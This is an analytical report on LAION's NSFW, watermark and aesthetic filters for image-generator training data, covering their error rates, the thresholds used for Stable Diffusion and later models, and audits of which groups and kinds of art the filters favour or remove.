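The EfficientNet's 96.45% covers only unsafe images, so it isn't directly comparable with the CLIP head's 96.1%, which covers both safe and unsafe images. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the EfficientNet's accuracy would be (96.45 + 92.04) / 2 = 94.2%. If the two test sets were equally hard, the CLIP head therefore had an error rate about a third lower.

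The size of the CLIP model made little difference to accuracy. In the announcement of LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues report 96.0% for a head on embeddings from the smaller ViT-B/32, a difference of about three images in 3,000. The design of the head seems to have mattered more. The *DataComp* researchers removed a preprocessing step that Autokeras had added, put in a normalisation layer and retrained the network on what they describe as the same data. *DataComp* reports 97.4% for the retrained network, against 96.1% for the original.

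Akyon and Temizel independently tested the EfficientNet classifier on three collections of images. It was 97.4% accurate on a collection with only two classes, safe and adult, but only 80.9% accurate on LSPD, which has the same five classes as LAION's training data. It did worst on "porn" and "sexy", so many of its mistakes may have come from confusing those two classes, which isn't an error when both count as unsafe.

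Akyon and Temizel conclude that LAION's classifier is inferior to their alternatives. It did do worse on LSPD, but most of the rival models had been trained on LSPD images and LAION's had not. On a third collection, NudeNet, LAION's classifier was the most accurate model in the comparison, at 88.9%. So labels from keyword searches, despite their circularity, were good enough to train a competitive classifier. This result applies only indirectly to the CLIP head, because the EfficientNet takes the image itself as input and could learn features that CLIP's embeddings leave out.

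### What 96% accuracy means on the web

Half of the CLIP head's test images were unsafe, so its flags, like the early detector's, are less reliable on the web than in the test. LAION published one accuracy figure for the head without saying how many of the errors were false alarms. Suppose that the errors are symmetric, so that the head misses 3.9% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 3.9% of harmless ones. Suppose also that 3% of web images are unsafe. For 100,000 images, this gives:

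- 3,000 × 0.961 = 2,883 unsafe images flagged
- 97,000 × 0.039 = 3,783 harmless images flagged

The head flags 6,666 images, or about 6.7%, and only 43% of the flags are right.

The head actually flagged far fewer images. Schuhmann and colleagues report 2.9% for the English part of LAION-5B at a threshold of 0.5, and 3.3% for the part in other languages. The 2.9% figure is incompatible with symmetric errors, because a false positive rate of 3.9% would lead the head to flag 3.9% of the images even if none were unsafe.

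The test result could still hold on the web if the errors are lopsided. With π for the share of unsafe images, m for the share of those that the head misses and f for its false positive rate,

share flagged = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

On a balanced test, 96.1% accuracy means only that m and f add up to 7.8%. Each row of the table below is consistent with both that accuracy and the detector flagging 2.9% of English images.

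| False positive rate (f) | Unsafe images missed (m) | Unsafe share of the dataset (π) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 66% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 32% |
| 2.9% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |

LAION's published figures are therefore consistent with all of the detector's flags being correct or all of them being wrong. Reporting the two error rates separately would have narrowed that range considerably.

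Neither error rate is likely to be the same on web data as in the test. The false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless images, because some kinds are much easier to classify than others. When Leu and colleagues ran the CLIP head on 11,685 photographs without people, at a threshold of 0.7, it flagged one. It made far more mistakes on harmless photographs of people, especially women. A dataset full of portraits will therefore produce many more false positives than one full of product shots and slides.

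Tests on less artificial mixtures confirm that flags are often wrong. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which presents a collection of AI-made images and their prompts, used a detector with LAION's five classes and added up the probabilities of the three unsafe ones. It then compared the detector's flags with hand labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images. Only 31.5% of the flagged images were unsafe. The detector caught 97.2% of the unsafe images by a direct count, but the paper's adjusted estimate is only 30.4%.

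*DataComp* has the closest thing to a test on ordinary web images. It ran its retrained head and Google's commercial detector on 40,000 random images from Common Crawl. Google's detector flagged 3.5% of them, and the head flagged 14.4% at a threshold of 0.1, 9.1% at 0.2 and 7.2% at 0.3. Even if the head flagged every image that Google's detector did, those images would make up only 24%, 38% and 49% of the head's flags at the three thresholds. Google's detector also makes mistakes, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how many of the head's flags were right.

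*DataComp* also reports that the head has a false positive rate of 3.6% relative to Google's detector at the 0.1 threshold. This doesn't fit the other numbers, because at least 10.9% of the images must have been flagged by the head but not by Google's detector. The researchers chose 0.1, a very cautious threshold, but unsafe images still got through. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) estimates that about 130 million of the 12.8 billion pairs in the filtered collection come from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as NSFW.

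Rarity also affects how to read an individual score. LAION describes punsafe as the probability that an image is unsafe, but a classifier learns probabilities for the mixture it trained on. About 40% of the 682,000 images carried an unsafe label. Suppose that the head learned from that mixture and that its scores are accurate for it. To adjust a score for the web, one multiplies its odds by the ratio between the odds of an unsafe image on the web and in training:

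web odds = punsafe / (1 − punsafe) × (0.03 / 0.97) / (0.40 / 0.60)

An image with a punsafe of 0.5 has web odds of about 0.046, or about a 4% chance of being unsafe. An even chance requires a punsafe of about 0.96. The real scores won't follow this formula exactly, since images found by keyword search are more typical of their class than most web images, but a punsafe of 0.5 still shouldn't be read as an even chance.

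Developers still use the detector. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* offers it as part of the company's software for preparing datasets. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) filtered LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, and kept only images with a score below 0.2, which was over 90% of them. The paper calls this threshold conservative. The threshold is sensible if letting an unsafe image through is much worse than losing a harmless one, but many of the dropped images were probably harmless.

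### Related detectors

**The 17-concept detector.** Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes with a safety checker that inspects finished images and replaces suspect ones with a black picture. Leu and colleagues describe how it works. The checker compares the image's ViT-L/14 embedding with 17 fixed text embeddings, each for an NSFW concept, and flags the image if

cos(e, cₖ) > t

for at least one concept embedding cₖ, where t is a threshold. It needs no training. In effect, it applies the keyword search that produced LAION's labels directly to each new image. LAION used a similar method to filter LAION-400M. The developers of the checker didn't disclose which concepts the 17 embeddings stand for.

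Of the 11,685 photographs without people, the checker flagged 131 and the CLIP head only one. The checker's mistakes included sausages, bananas and doughnuts, the last apparently flagged mainly because of the hole. A fixed concept embedding can't distinguish a sexual shape from similarly shaped food, but a head trained on thousands of neutral examples can learn the difference. However, the head flagged more of the harmless photographs of people than the checker did.

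An image can be disturbing without being sexual, so Schuhmann and colleagues also ran Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for broader offensive content. Q16 was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated on a five-point scale from immoral to moral, and it treats photographs with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. Few of the photographs contained nudity, so Q16 detects pornography poorly and can't replace the NSFW detector.

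In LAION-5B, the images Q16 flagged often had captions mentioning weapons, murder, slavery or racism, and many were pornographic. Q16 also tends to flag Halloween costumes, zombies, and pictures from films, games and comics. Whether a horror film poster belongs in a training set depends on what the generator is for, but a fixed classifier applies the same criteria in every case. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and Brack) presents newer models that judge images against a written policy, which the user can change. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier safeguards, but the models have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, so running them on billions of images takes far more compute than applying a head to stored embeddings.

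Stock-photo sites print watermarks across their previews, and a generator trained on enough of these images will draw watermarks too. LAION trained a watermark detector on 90,000 images, about half of them watermarked. Schuhmann and colleagues found most of the watermarked images by searching LAION-400M for phrases such as "cat watermark" and "landscape watermark". The unwatermarked images included slides and memes, so that the detector wouldn't treat all text as a watermark. At a threshold of 0.8, it flagged 6.1% of LAION-5B's English image-text pairs, about twice the share that the NSFW detector flagged at 0.5.

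Nobody knows how many of those flags are right, because the team gave up on building a test set. People couldn't agree on what a watermark is. Some counted small transparent text at the bottom of a picture, and others didn't. The team instead chose a model by "consensual judgment" and describes it as good at spotting obvious watermarks, like those of the big stock-photo sites.

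## From scores to training sets: thresholds and what they leave

Choosing a threshold turns a score into a filter. LAION released both the scores and ready-made subsets of its English-captioned pairs, selected with V2 of the aesthetic predictor. Schuhmann gives the subsets' sizes, out of a total of 2.37 billion pairs.

| Lowest score kept | Pairs left | Share of English pairs | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
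| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | 1 in 2 |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% | 2 in 5 |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 1 in 4 |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.51% | 1 in 200 |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% | 1 in 800 |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% | 1 in 3,800 |

Each subset contains all the subsets with higher thresholds. Most scores lie near the middle of the scale, so raising the threshold by a quarter of a point removes a much larger share of the remaining images when the threshold is already high. Going from 4.5 to 4.75 removes 22% of them, and going from 6 to 6.25 removes 75%.

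Strict thresholds can leave too few images of rare subjects for a generator to learn from. If the English pairs include 10,000 pictures of an unusual musical instrument, and their scores are distributed like those of the full set, a threshold of 5 leaves about 2,500, a threshold of 6 about 50, and a threshold of 6.5 two or three. A generator can't learn to draw the instrument from three pictures, so the strictest subsets are suitable only for fine-tuning a generator that has already learned from a larger set.

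LAION's argument for a threshold of 5 dates from V1. After looking at samples, LAION judged that everything above 5 was aesthetically good enough and that images below 5 were of limited use for training generators. But V2 scored only 25% of the English pairs at 5 or higher, compared with 43% for V1, so the same threshold now removes at least 300 million images that had passed with V1.

### The filters behind Stable Diffusion

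A team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser developed the first Stable Diffusion models. The filters for each version are listed in model cards, which are short documents about a model and its training. The version 1 settings come from *Stable Diffusion*, and the version 2 settings come from *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* and *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, all hosted on Hugging Face.

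| Version | Aesthetic score | punsafe threshold | Other conditions | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | No threshold | None listed | None at first, then at least 1024 × 1024 pixels | 237,000, then 194,000 |
| 1.2 | Above 5 | None listed | At least 512 × 512 pixels, watermark probability below 0.5 | 515,000 more |
| 2.0 (base) | At least 4.5 | 0.1 | None at first, then at least 512 × 512 pixels | 550,000, then 850,000 |
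| 2.1 (base) | At least 4.5 | 0.98 | Same dataset as 2.0 | 220,000 more |

Versions 1.3 and 1.4 continued from 1.2, also on images with scores above 5. The card has two entries for 1.4, one with 195,000 further steps on the same images as 1.2 and one with 225,000 on LAION's ready-made subset.

The team trained Stable Diffusion V1 on the subset with scores of 5 and higher only in the later part of training, though Schuhmann writes that they used this subset to train the model. By the longer count for version 1.4, 431,000 of its 1,171,000 steps, or 37%, came before the team applied any aesthetic threshold. Those early steps included low-scoring images, and the rest used only the high-scoring quarter.

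The team trained version 2.0 from scratch, using both filters from the first step. They lowered the aesthetic threshold to 4.5, which doubled the number of images available before the other filters were applied, and added a strict NSFW threshold.

A punsafe threshold of 0.1 is stricter than one of 0.98, because the filter drops images that score above the threshold. At 0.1 it removes every image the detector rates as even slightly likely to be unsafe, while at 0.98 it removes only those rated almost certain to be. The card for 2.1 calls 0.1 "conservative", and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) describes the filtering for 2.1 as "less restrictive".

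The difference between the thresholds is larger than it looks, because unsafe images are much rarer on the web than in the detector's training data. Under the assumptions used earlier to correct for this, an image at 2.0's punsafe threshold of 0.1 has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, so 2.0's filter dropped some images that were almost certainly harmless. At 2.1's threshold of 0.98, the chance is about 70%, so 2.1's filter kept some images that were probably unsafe.

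The looser threshold applied to only a small part of 2.1's training. The base model trained for 1.4 million steps at 0.1 and then 220,000 at 0.98, so the steps at 0.98 make up 14% of the total. For the larger, 768-by-768-pixel version of 2.1, Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* lists 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. The steps at 0.98 are about 8% of that model's training. Even so, according to Stability AI, many prompts that had worked in version 1 worked again in version 2.1.

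### Why strict thresholds enlarge small differences

If one kind of picture scores slightly higher than another on average, a lenient threshold barely changes the balance between them, but a strict one can change it a lot. For example, suppose LAION's English pairs include equal numbers of sunsets and bicycles, and the scores of each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Sunsets score 0.25 standard deviations higher on average, a small gap of about an eighth of a point near the top of V2's scale.

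Let bicycles score like LAION's English pairs as a whole. The share of images that LAION's subset keeps at each threshold then gives z, the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the bicycles' average. With Φ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point, the two keep rates are

bicycles: 1 − Φ(z)

sunsets: 1 − Φ(z − 0.25)

| Threshold | z | Bicycles kept | Sunsets kept | Ratio | Sunsets' share of the kept pictures |
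|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.02 | 51% | 60% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 25% | 34% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.51% | 1.01% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 6.5 | 3.47 | 0.026% | 0.065% | 2.5 | 71% |

At a threshold of 6.5, sunsets are 2.5 times as likely as bicycles to survive, although most bicycles and most sunsets have similar scores. The reason is that the bell curve falls more and more steeply away from its centre. At a score z standard deviations above the bicycles' average, there are

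exp(0.25z − 0.03)

sunsets for every bicycle, so each further standard deviation multiplies the ratio by 1.28. The ratio has no upper limit.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of sunsets or bicycles, and the normal distribution is only an approximation. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) plots the aesthetic scores of 39 million images, and their distribution is close to a bell curve. LAION's own counts fit less well. The step from 4.5 to 5 implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the step from 5 to 6 implies only about 0.5, so very high scores are rarer than a single bell curve would predict.

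LAION's counts also show that a small difference in scores matters more at a higher threshold, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose every sunset image scores 0.25 points higher than a matching bicycle image. The share of sunsets above 6.5 is then the same as the share of bicycles above 6.25. LAION found 3 million images above 6.25 and 625,000 above 6.5, so sunsets would be 4.8 times as likely to pass a threshold of 6.5. At a threshold of 5, they would be only 1.6 times as likely to pass, because LAION found 939 million images above 4.75 and 600 million above 5.

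A developer who tests a filter at a threshold of 5 and then raises it to 6.5 for the last stage of training can't assume the balance of subjects will stay similar.

### Filters multiply

Training images usually have to pass several filters. The share that survives all of them is

k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × …

where each k is the share that a filter keeps of the images that reach it. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reports a sequence of three. Its developers discarded images in which required text was missing or illegible, then images that matched their prompts poorly, and finally those outside the top 70% by aesthetic score. Each rule sounds mild, but only 46% of the images from the English source and 45% from the Chinese one survived.

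Multiplying keep rates measured separately doesn't give the share of images that passes several filters, because each filter changes the mix of images that reaches the next. The 39 million images in the bell-curve plot had already passed a filter for size and shape, and their average score was about 5. The median score for all of LAION's English pairs is about 4.5. One likely explanation is that larger images tend to score higher. If so, an aesthetic threshold of 5 removes a smaller share of images after a size filter than before it.

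LAION's V1 subsets show a weaker link of this kind. LAION dropped images with a watermark probability of 0.8 or more or a punsafe of 0.5 or more, then kept those with an aesthetic score above 7. About 138 million images in LAION-5B scored above 7, and 120 million of them, or 87%, remained in the subset. If watermarked and unsafe images had been equally common at every score, about 91% would have remained, based on the rates for English pairs. LAION's rounding could account for most of the gap.

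Developers sometimes run several detectors for the same problem. For its open dataset, *MONET* (2026) removed every image that at least one detector flagged as NSFW or watermarked. An internal watermark detector removed 2.70 million images, and LAION's removed another 0.66 million. This rule catches more watermarks, but false positives also accumulate. If two detectors each wrongly flag a different 4% of harmless images, the dataset loses 8% of its harmless images.

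### Whom the similarity cut removes

The CLIP similarity cut, which LAION made before using either head, affects some groups of people more than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Rachel Hong, William Agnew and colleagues tested a similar cut on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the collection behind the DataComp benchmark. They kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption were most similar, which meant a threshold of 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

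To compare men and women, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of the images. It found exactly one face in each of about 11,000. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before the cut, and 63.9% more after it. Images labelled male were therefore about 15% more likely to be kept than those labelled female (1.639 / 1.421 = 1.15).

Female faces passed the filter more often than male faces when the software judged them to be under 20, but less often when it judged them to be older. Women the software placed in their sixties were rarer in the collection than men of that age and also less likely to pass.

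The filter also kept captions containing words such as "lesbian", "transgender" or "bisexual" less often than those with other identity terms. It kept 48% of images with English captions, against 30% of the whole collection, which raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. Websites with non-Western national domains lost more of their images than those with Western ones. Stock-photo sites had the highest keep rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next.

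Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups that start with few images also lose a larger share of them. It holds for women overall and for most languages, but not for race. Images of people their method classed as white made up about two-thirds of the single-face images, yet survived filtering less often than images of people it classed as Black or Latino.

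The result for language may not carry over to LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues argue that LAION's non-English collection also favours Western languages, but they tested a CLIP model trained on English captions, not the multilingual version that LAION used.

Software also guessed the gender, age and race of the people in the images, and such software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Even if the labels are right, differences in captions may cause a gap in keep rates. A website that describes its pictures carefully will have a high keep rate whoever appears in them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that CLIP rejects images because of the people they show. Either way, the generator has fewer examples of the groups with lower keep rates to learn from.

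Later filters can widen or narrow these gaps. If an aesthetic filter and an NSFW filter each gave images of men a further 15% advantage, the three filters together would make images of men about 1.5 times as likely to survive as images of women (1.15³). If the aesthetic filter favoured women by 15% instead, it would cancel the effect of the similarity cut. Measuring how a whole sequence of filters affects a group therefore requires counting that group's images before the first filter and after the last.

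### Filters in use in 2025 and 2026

LAION's heads are still easy to obtain. Version 26.04 of NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's software for preparing training data, came out in April 2026 and includes LAION's NSFW detector and an aesthetic filter that NVIDIA identifies as V2 in *image.classifiers.aesthetic*.

The default threshold is 0.5 for both filters, although their scales are very different. For the NSFW filter, 0.5 is a moderate setting. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter* removes images that score below 0.5, but almost no images score that low on V2's scale, so the default removes almost nothing. Even on V1's scale, where scores were more spread out, only about 0.1% of LAION's English pairs scored below 1. NVIDIA advises users to look at a sample of scores and adjust the thresholds.

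Some developers of large generators also use LAION's models. *HiDream-I1* (2025), which describes a generator with 17 billion parameters, cites LAION's aesthetic predictor, NSFW detector and watermark detector. *HiDream-O1-Image* cites the same three for a generator with versions of 8 billion and more than 200 billion parameters. Neither paper gives a threshold. Their reference for the aesthetic predictor leads to V1, which LAION trained on a few thousand ratings of AI-made images. The developers may have used V2 and cited the wrong page, but if they used V1, their aesthetic filter was much less reliable than it could have been.

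Others have moved to newer scoring models, several of which are vision-language models that take an image and a question and answer in words. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) used one called ArtiMuse for its later training stages, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) used it to filter its whole collection. *Intern Lumina U2* used Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. It chose one of four score bands for each image, and the developers averaged the bands, weighted by the probability the model gave each, to get a score from 0 to 100.

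| Report | Aesthetic filter | Aesthetic threshold | NSFW filter | NSFW threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HiDream-I1*, *HiDream-O1-Image* | LAION's predictor | Not given | LAION's detector | Not given |
| *Mage-Flow* | "Aesthetic-V2.5" | 4.5, then 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5 | Not named | 0.1 |
| *JoyAI-Image* | Not named, later ArtiMuse | 3.0, then 4.6; ArtiMuse 60, then 65 | Not named | Not given |
| *LLaDA-Image* | ArtiMuse | 60 | Not among its three filtering stages | – |
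| *Intern Lumina U2* | Qwen3-VL | Top 70%, about 74 | Not among its three filtering rules | – |

*Mage-Flow* and *JoyAI-Image* both raise the aesthetic threshold as training proceeds. The generator trains first on a broad set of small images, then on fewer, larger and higher-scoring ones. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained in a similar order. *Mage-Flow* keeps its NSFW threshold at 0.1 throughout. Stable Diffusion 2.0 also used 0.1, though possibly with a different detector.

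Thresholds from different predictors aren't comparable, so a threshold is informative only alongside the name of the predictor and the share of images it keeps. *Mage-Flow* sets its final aesthetic threshold at 6.5 on "Aesthetic-V2.5". The same threshold on V2 would keep one English pair in 3,800. But LAION hadn't released a successor to V2 by January 2026, so "Aesthetic-V2.5" is presumably someone else's model, and 6.5 may be far more common on its scale.

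The developers of WeLM-Image and MOSS-Image rely less on cutoffs. *WeLM-Image* describes a scoring model based on choices by people or AI models between two images. The team uses the scores to adjust the mixture of images for different training stages. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* reports a test of an extra filter for brightness, aspect ratio and other properties, which kept 43% of 1.18 billion records. An early version of the generator did worse after training on the filtered images, especially at drawing text, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the team dropped the filter.

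Safety filters are harder to compare because developers often disclose little about them. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes its NSFW filter as excluding sexual, violent and other offensive material. This covers more than LAION's detector was built to find, but this description doesn't show how many harmless images the filter removed. Even when developers name the detector, readers also need to know its threshold. In DataComp's test on random web images, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 doubled the share that the same detector flagged.

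For some generators, even the source of the images is unclear. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers usually don't disclose details of their training data. Taylor and colleagues point to Stability AI, whose early model cards named LAION's datasets and gave exact thresholds. The 2024 card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suggest that scrutiny of LAION and AI companies has made developers more secretive. If so, criticism of the openly documented filters has made their replacements harder to examine.

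## Which images the aesthetic predictor favours

Strict thresholds magnify the effect of small score differences, so a training set can change even if V2 scores some kinds of pictures only slightly higher. Taylor and colleagues looked for such differences in three collections. The largest was LAION-Aesthetics, here meaning the roughly 1.2 billion English-captioned images that score at least 4.5. The others were 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt. They mainly compared images above and below a score of 6.5, because the subset above it is popular for fine-tuning generators. Only about one LAION-Aesthetics image in 1,900 scores that high.

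In small random samples from each score range, 11 of the 27 images that scored 6.5 or more showed landscapes or nature, 9 showed cities and 7 showed people. Of the 40 that scored below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects, 10 showed people and 7 were abstract art.

### Websites

In LAION-Aesthetics as a whole, the 25 most common web domains supply about 36% of the images. Most of these domains are online shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts. Among images the predictor scores above 6.5, the top 25 domains supply about 52%, and 12 of them are not in the overall top 25. Those 12 are mainly smaller sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px.

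An earlier study, *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (Willison, 2022), found a similar shift at a threshold of 6. Willison and Andy Baio built a search engine for the 12,096,835 images in that subset. Pinterest's main image server supplied 8.6% of them, whereas Pinterest supplies about 2.6% of LAION-5B. Shopify's share was slightly lower in the subset than in LAION-5B, at 2.0% compared with 2.4%. The subset's second-largest source was Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters.

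Baio also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists' names. The most frequent was Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and gardens, with 9,268 images. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name was then very popular in prompts, had 15. A generator using this subset would be trained on many Kinkade images, but the counts don't show that V2 favours him, because Baio and Willison had no counts for lower-scoring images and his pictures may be common on the web. A Hugging Face listing of images that score above 6.5 includes a Kinkade jigsaw puzzle called "A Peaceful Retreat" (6.58) and a mountain river at sunrise (6.63).

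### Words in captions

To find out which people appear in the high-scoring images, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words such as "woman", "gay" and "Muslim". They measured the results with pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [ P(word and pass) / (P(word) × P(pass)) ]

Here "pass" means scoring at least 6.5. The fraction is the pass rate of images whose captions contain the word, divided by the pass rate of all images. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images pass and 200 captions contain the word "lighthouse". At the average pass rate of 1%, 2 of the 200 lighthouse images would pass. If 8 pass, their pass rate is four times the average, and with base-2 logarithms the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. If only 1 passes, the PMI is log₂ 0.5 = −1. A PMI of 0 means that images with the word in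 their captions pass at the average rate.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms and appeared in the most captions of images scoring above 6.5 (15,706). Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common above that threshold than chance would predict. Counting plurals, 102 captions there contained "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender" and 2 "bisexual", and none contained "non-binary". Among religious groups, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were mentioned more often than expected, and Jews and Muslims less often.

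Terms with the same PMI can cover very different numbers of images. "White" and "Latino", counted with their variants, both had a PMI of −0.95, so images captioned with either passed at about half the average rate (or 39% of it, if the logarithm is natural). But among images scoring above 6.5, 9,617 had captions containing "white" or "whites", and only 26 had captions containing a form of "Latino".

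Most of those 9,617 captions probably don't describe people. The search also matches "white" in "white dress" and "black and white photograph". "Christian" is also a first name, "African" can describe an elephant, and a caption containing "Buddhist" may belong to a picture of a temple. This could explain why mentions of Asians and Africans did better than mentions of Europeans. Taylor and colleagues suggest another reason, that people seldom mention in a caption that someone is white. Either way, the results show more about which captions go with high scores than about how V2 scores the people in the pictures.

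The difference between "woman" and "man" is harder to dismiss, because both words usually refer to people or to products for them. But the two sets of pictures may differ in other ways. For example, if "woman" appears more often in captions for paintings and posed portraits, and "man" in captions for news photographs, V2 could produce the gap without responding to gender.

The gap is also in the opposite direction to the effect of the CLIP similarity cut, which favoured images of men. It isn't known whether the two effects cancel out, because the two studies used different collections and methods.

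### Museum objects

The Metropolitan Museum's records describe what each of its images shows, so the audit didn't have to rely on web captions. Only 177 of the 249,351 images scored 6.5 or more. The table gives results for 10 of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Score 6 or more | Score 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% | 35 |
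| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
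| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that V2 has an "imperial gaze", meaning that it ranks art by white, western tastes. They point out that no African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian work scored 6.5 or higher. But no Greek or Roman work did either, and the Greek and Roman department has the lowest median score in the museum, even though Greek sculpture is central to the western idea of art.

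Some departments had no images above 6.5, and the type of object explains this better than its culture does. Only one of the 37,709 images from European Sculpture and Decorative Arts scored above 6.5. At that rate, we would expect about 0.2 images from the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, so finding none is unsurprising. The two departments also have almost identical median scores. At the threshold of 6, where there are more images to compare, Islamic art passed more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts.

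Nearly all of the 177 top images are flat works: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, 2 drawings, a tempera painting and a piece of stained glass. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the images. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may partly explain the differences between cultures.

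Flat works don't all score highly, however, as drawings and prints passed a threshold of 6 only 0.7% of the time, against 21% for European paintings. The departments also mix different kinds of work. Islamic Art includes ceramics and carpets as well as painted manuscript pages, so its low median doesn't show how V2 scores Islamic painting. Comparing manuscript pages with European paintings of similar size and subject would be a much better test for a cultural preference, and the museum's records would make this possible.

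museum-digital, an online platform for museum collections, has used LAION's predictor to sort more than a million pictures of objects. Its team had the impression, which it didn't measure, that the score depended mostly on lighting, contrast, composition and the camera. A well-lit object in the centre of the frame seemed to score far higher than a grey object on a black background or several objects scattered around the picture. Paintings seemed to score only slightly higher than tools. The team noticed no bias by subject, but says it would expect some. If this impression is right, much of what V2 does with museum objects is what a quality filter should do, since a dim photograph of a vase is a poor example for a generator regardless of who made the vase.

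### Paintings

WikiArt allows a cleaner comparison, because all its images are art and most are paintings. The collection mainly covers Western artists from about 1850 to 1950.

| Genre | Images | Median score | Score 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 | 0.2% |
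| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0% |

The top three genres make up 39% of WikiArt and 73% of its images that score above 6.5. Differences between artists are larger. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of Paris streets, 208 scored 6.5 or more, as did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. Only 1 of 762 works by Pablo Picasso scored that high, and none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí or the 107 by Andy Warhol did.

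Cortès and Blanchard account for most of the cityscapes' lead at this threshold. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, the two painters produced 376 of the 539 that pass. Of the other 4,218 cityscapes, 163 pass, or 3.9%, about the same rate as for landscapes. So V2 scores cityscapes, portraits and landscapes well above abstract art, but the cityscapes' lead over the other two comes largely from a particular kind of Paris street scene.

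The audit by Taylor and colleagues also links the high scores of images with captions about women to the "male gaze" of western art, in which artists depict women to please male viewers. If V2 had learned to favour such pictures, WikiArt's nude paintings should score well, but they passed 6.5 about thirty times less often than its portraits. Many of the nudes may be in modern styles, which would lower their scores. The male gaze is still a possible interpretation of the caption counts, but the WikiArt results give it little support.

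### Why these pictures score high

About 60% of V2's training images were photographs, which Taylor and colleagues suggest is why it favours realistic pictures. They describe V2 as closer to "a measure of photorealism" than a measure of aesthetics, but several of their results don't fit that description. At the Metropolitan Museum, 1.5% of European paintings scored 6.5 or more, compared with 0.2% of photographs, although many of the museum's photographs are old and monochrome, which may lower their scores. Woodblock prints with black outlines and flat areas of colour made up a third of the museum's top images. On WikiArt, the median score was 5.89 for Impressionism and 5.87 for Realism, even though Impressionist paintings look less like photographs.

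The high-scoring works all show a recognisable and usually pleasant scene. This preference could still come from the ratings of photographs. Contest photographers take many pictures of coasts, streets and faces, and CLIP gives a painting of a street an embedding fairly close to that of a photograph of one. A linear head that learned to score photographs of attractive streets highly would then also score paintings of them highly. Abstract paintings resemble few of the contest photographs, so V2 has fewer relevant training examples and tends to predict a middling score.

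The other suspected cause is the narrow group of raters. Buschek and Thorp argue that a very small number of people have an outsized influence on what generators treat as attractive. They cite the AI enthusiasts who supplied the SAC ratings and, as an example from the photography site, a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin. They show who the raters were but don't compare the raters' taste with anyone else's.

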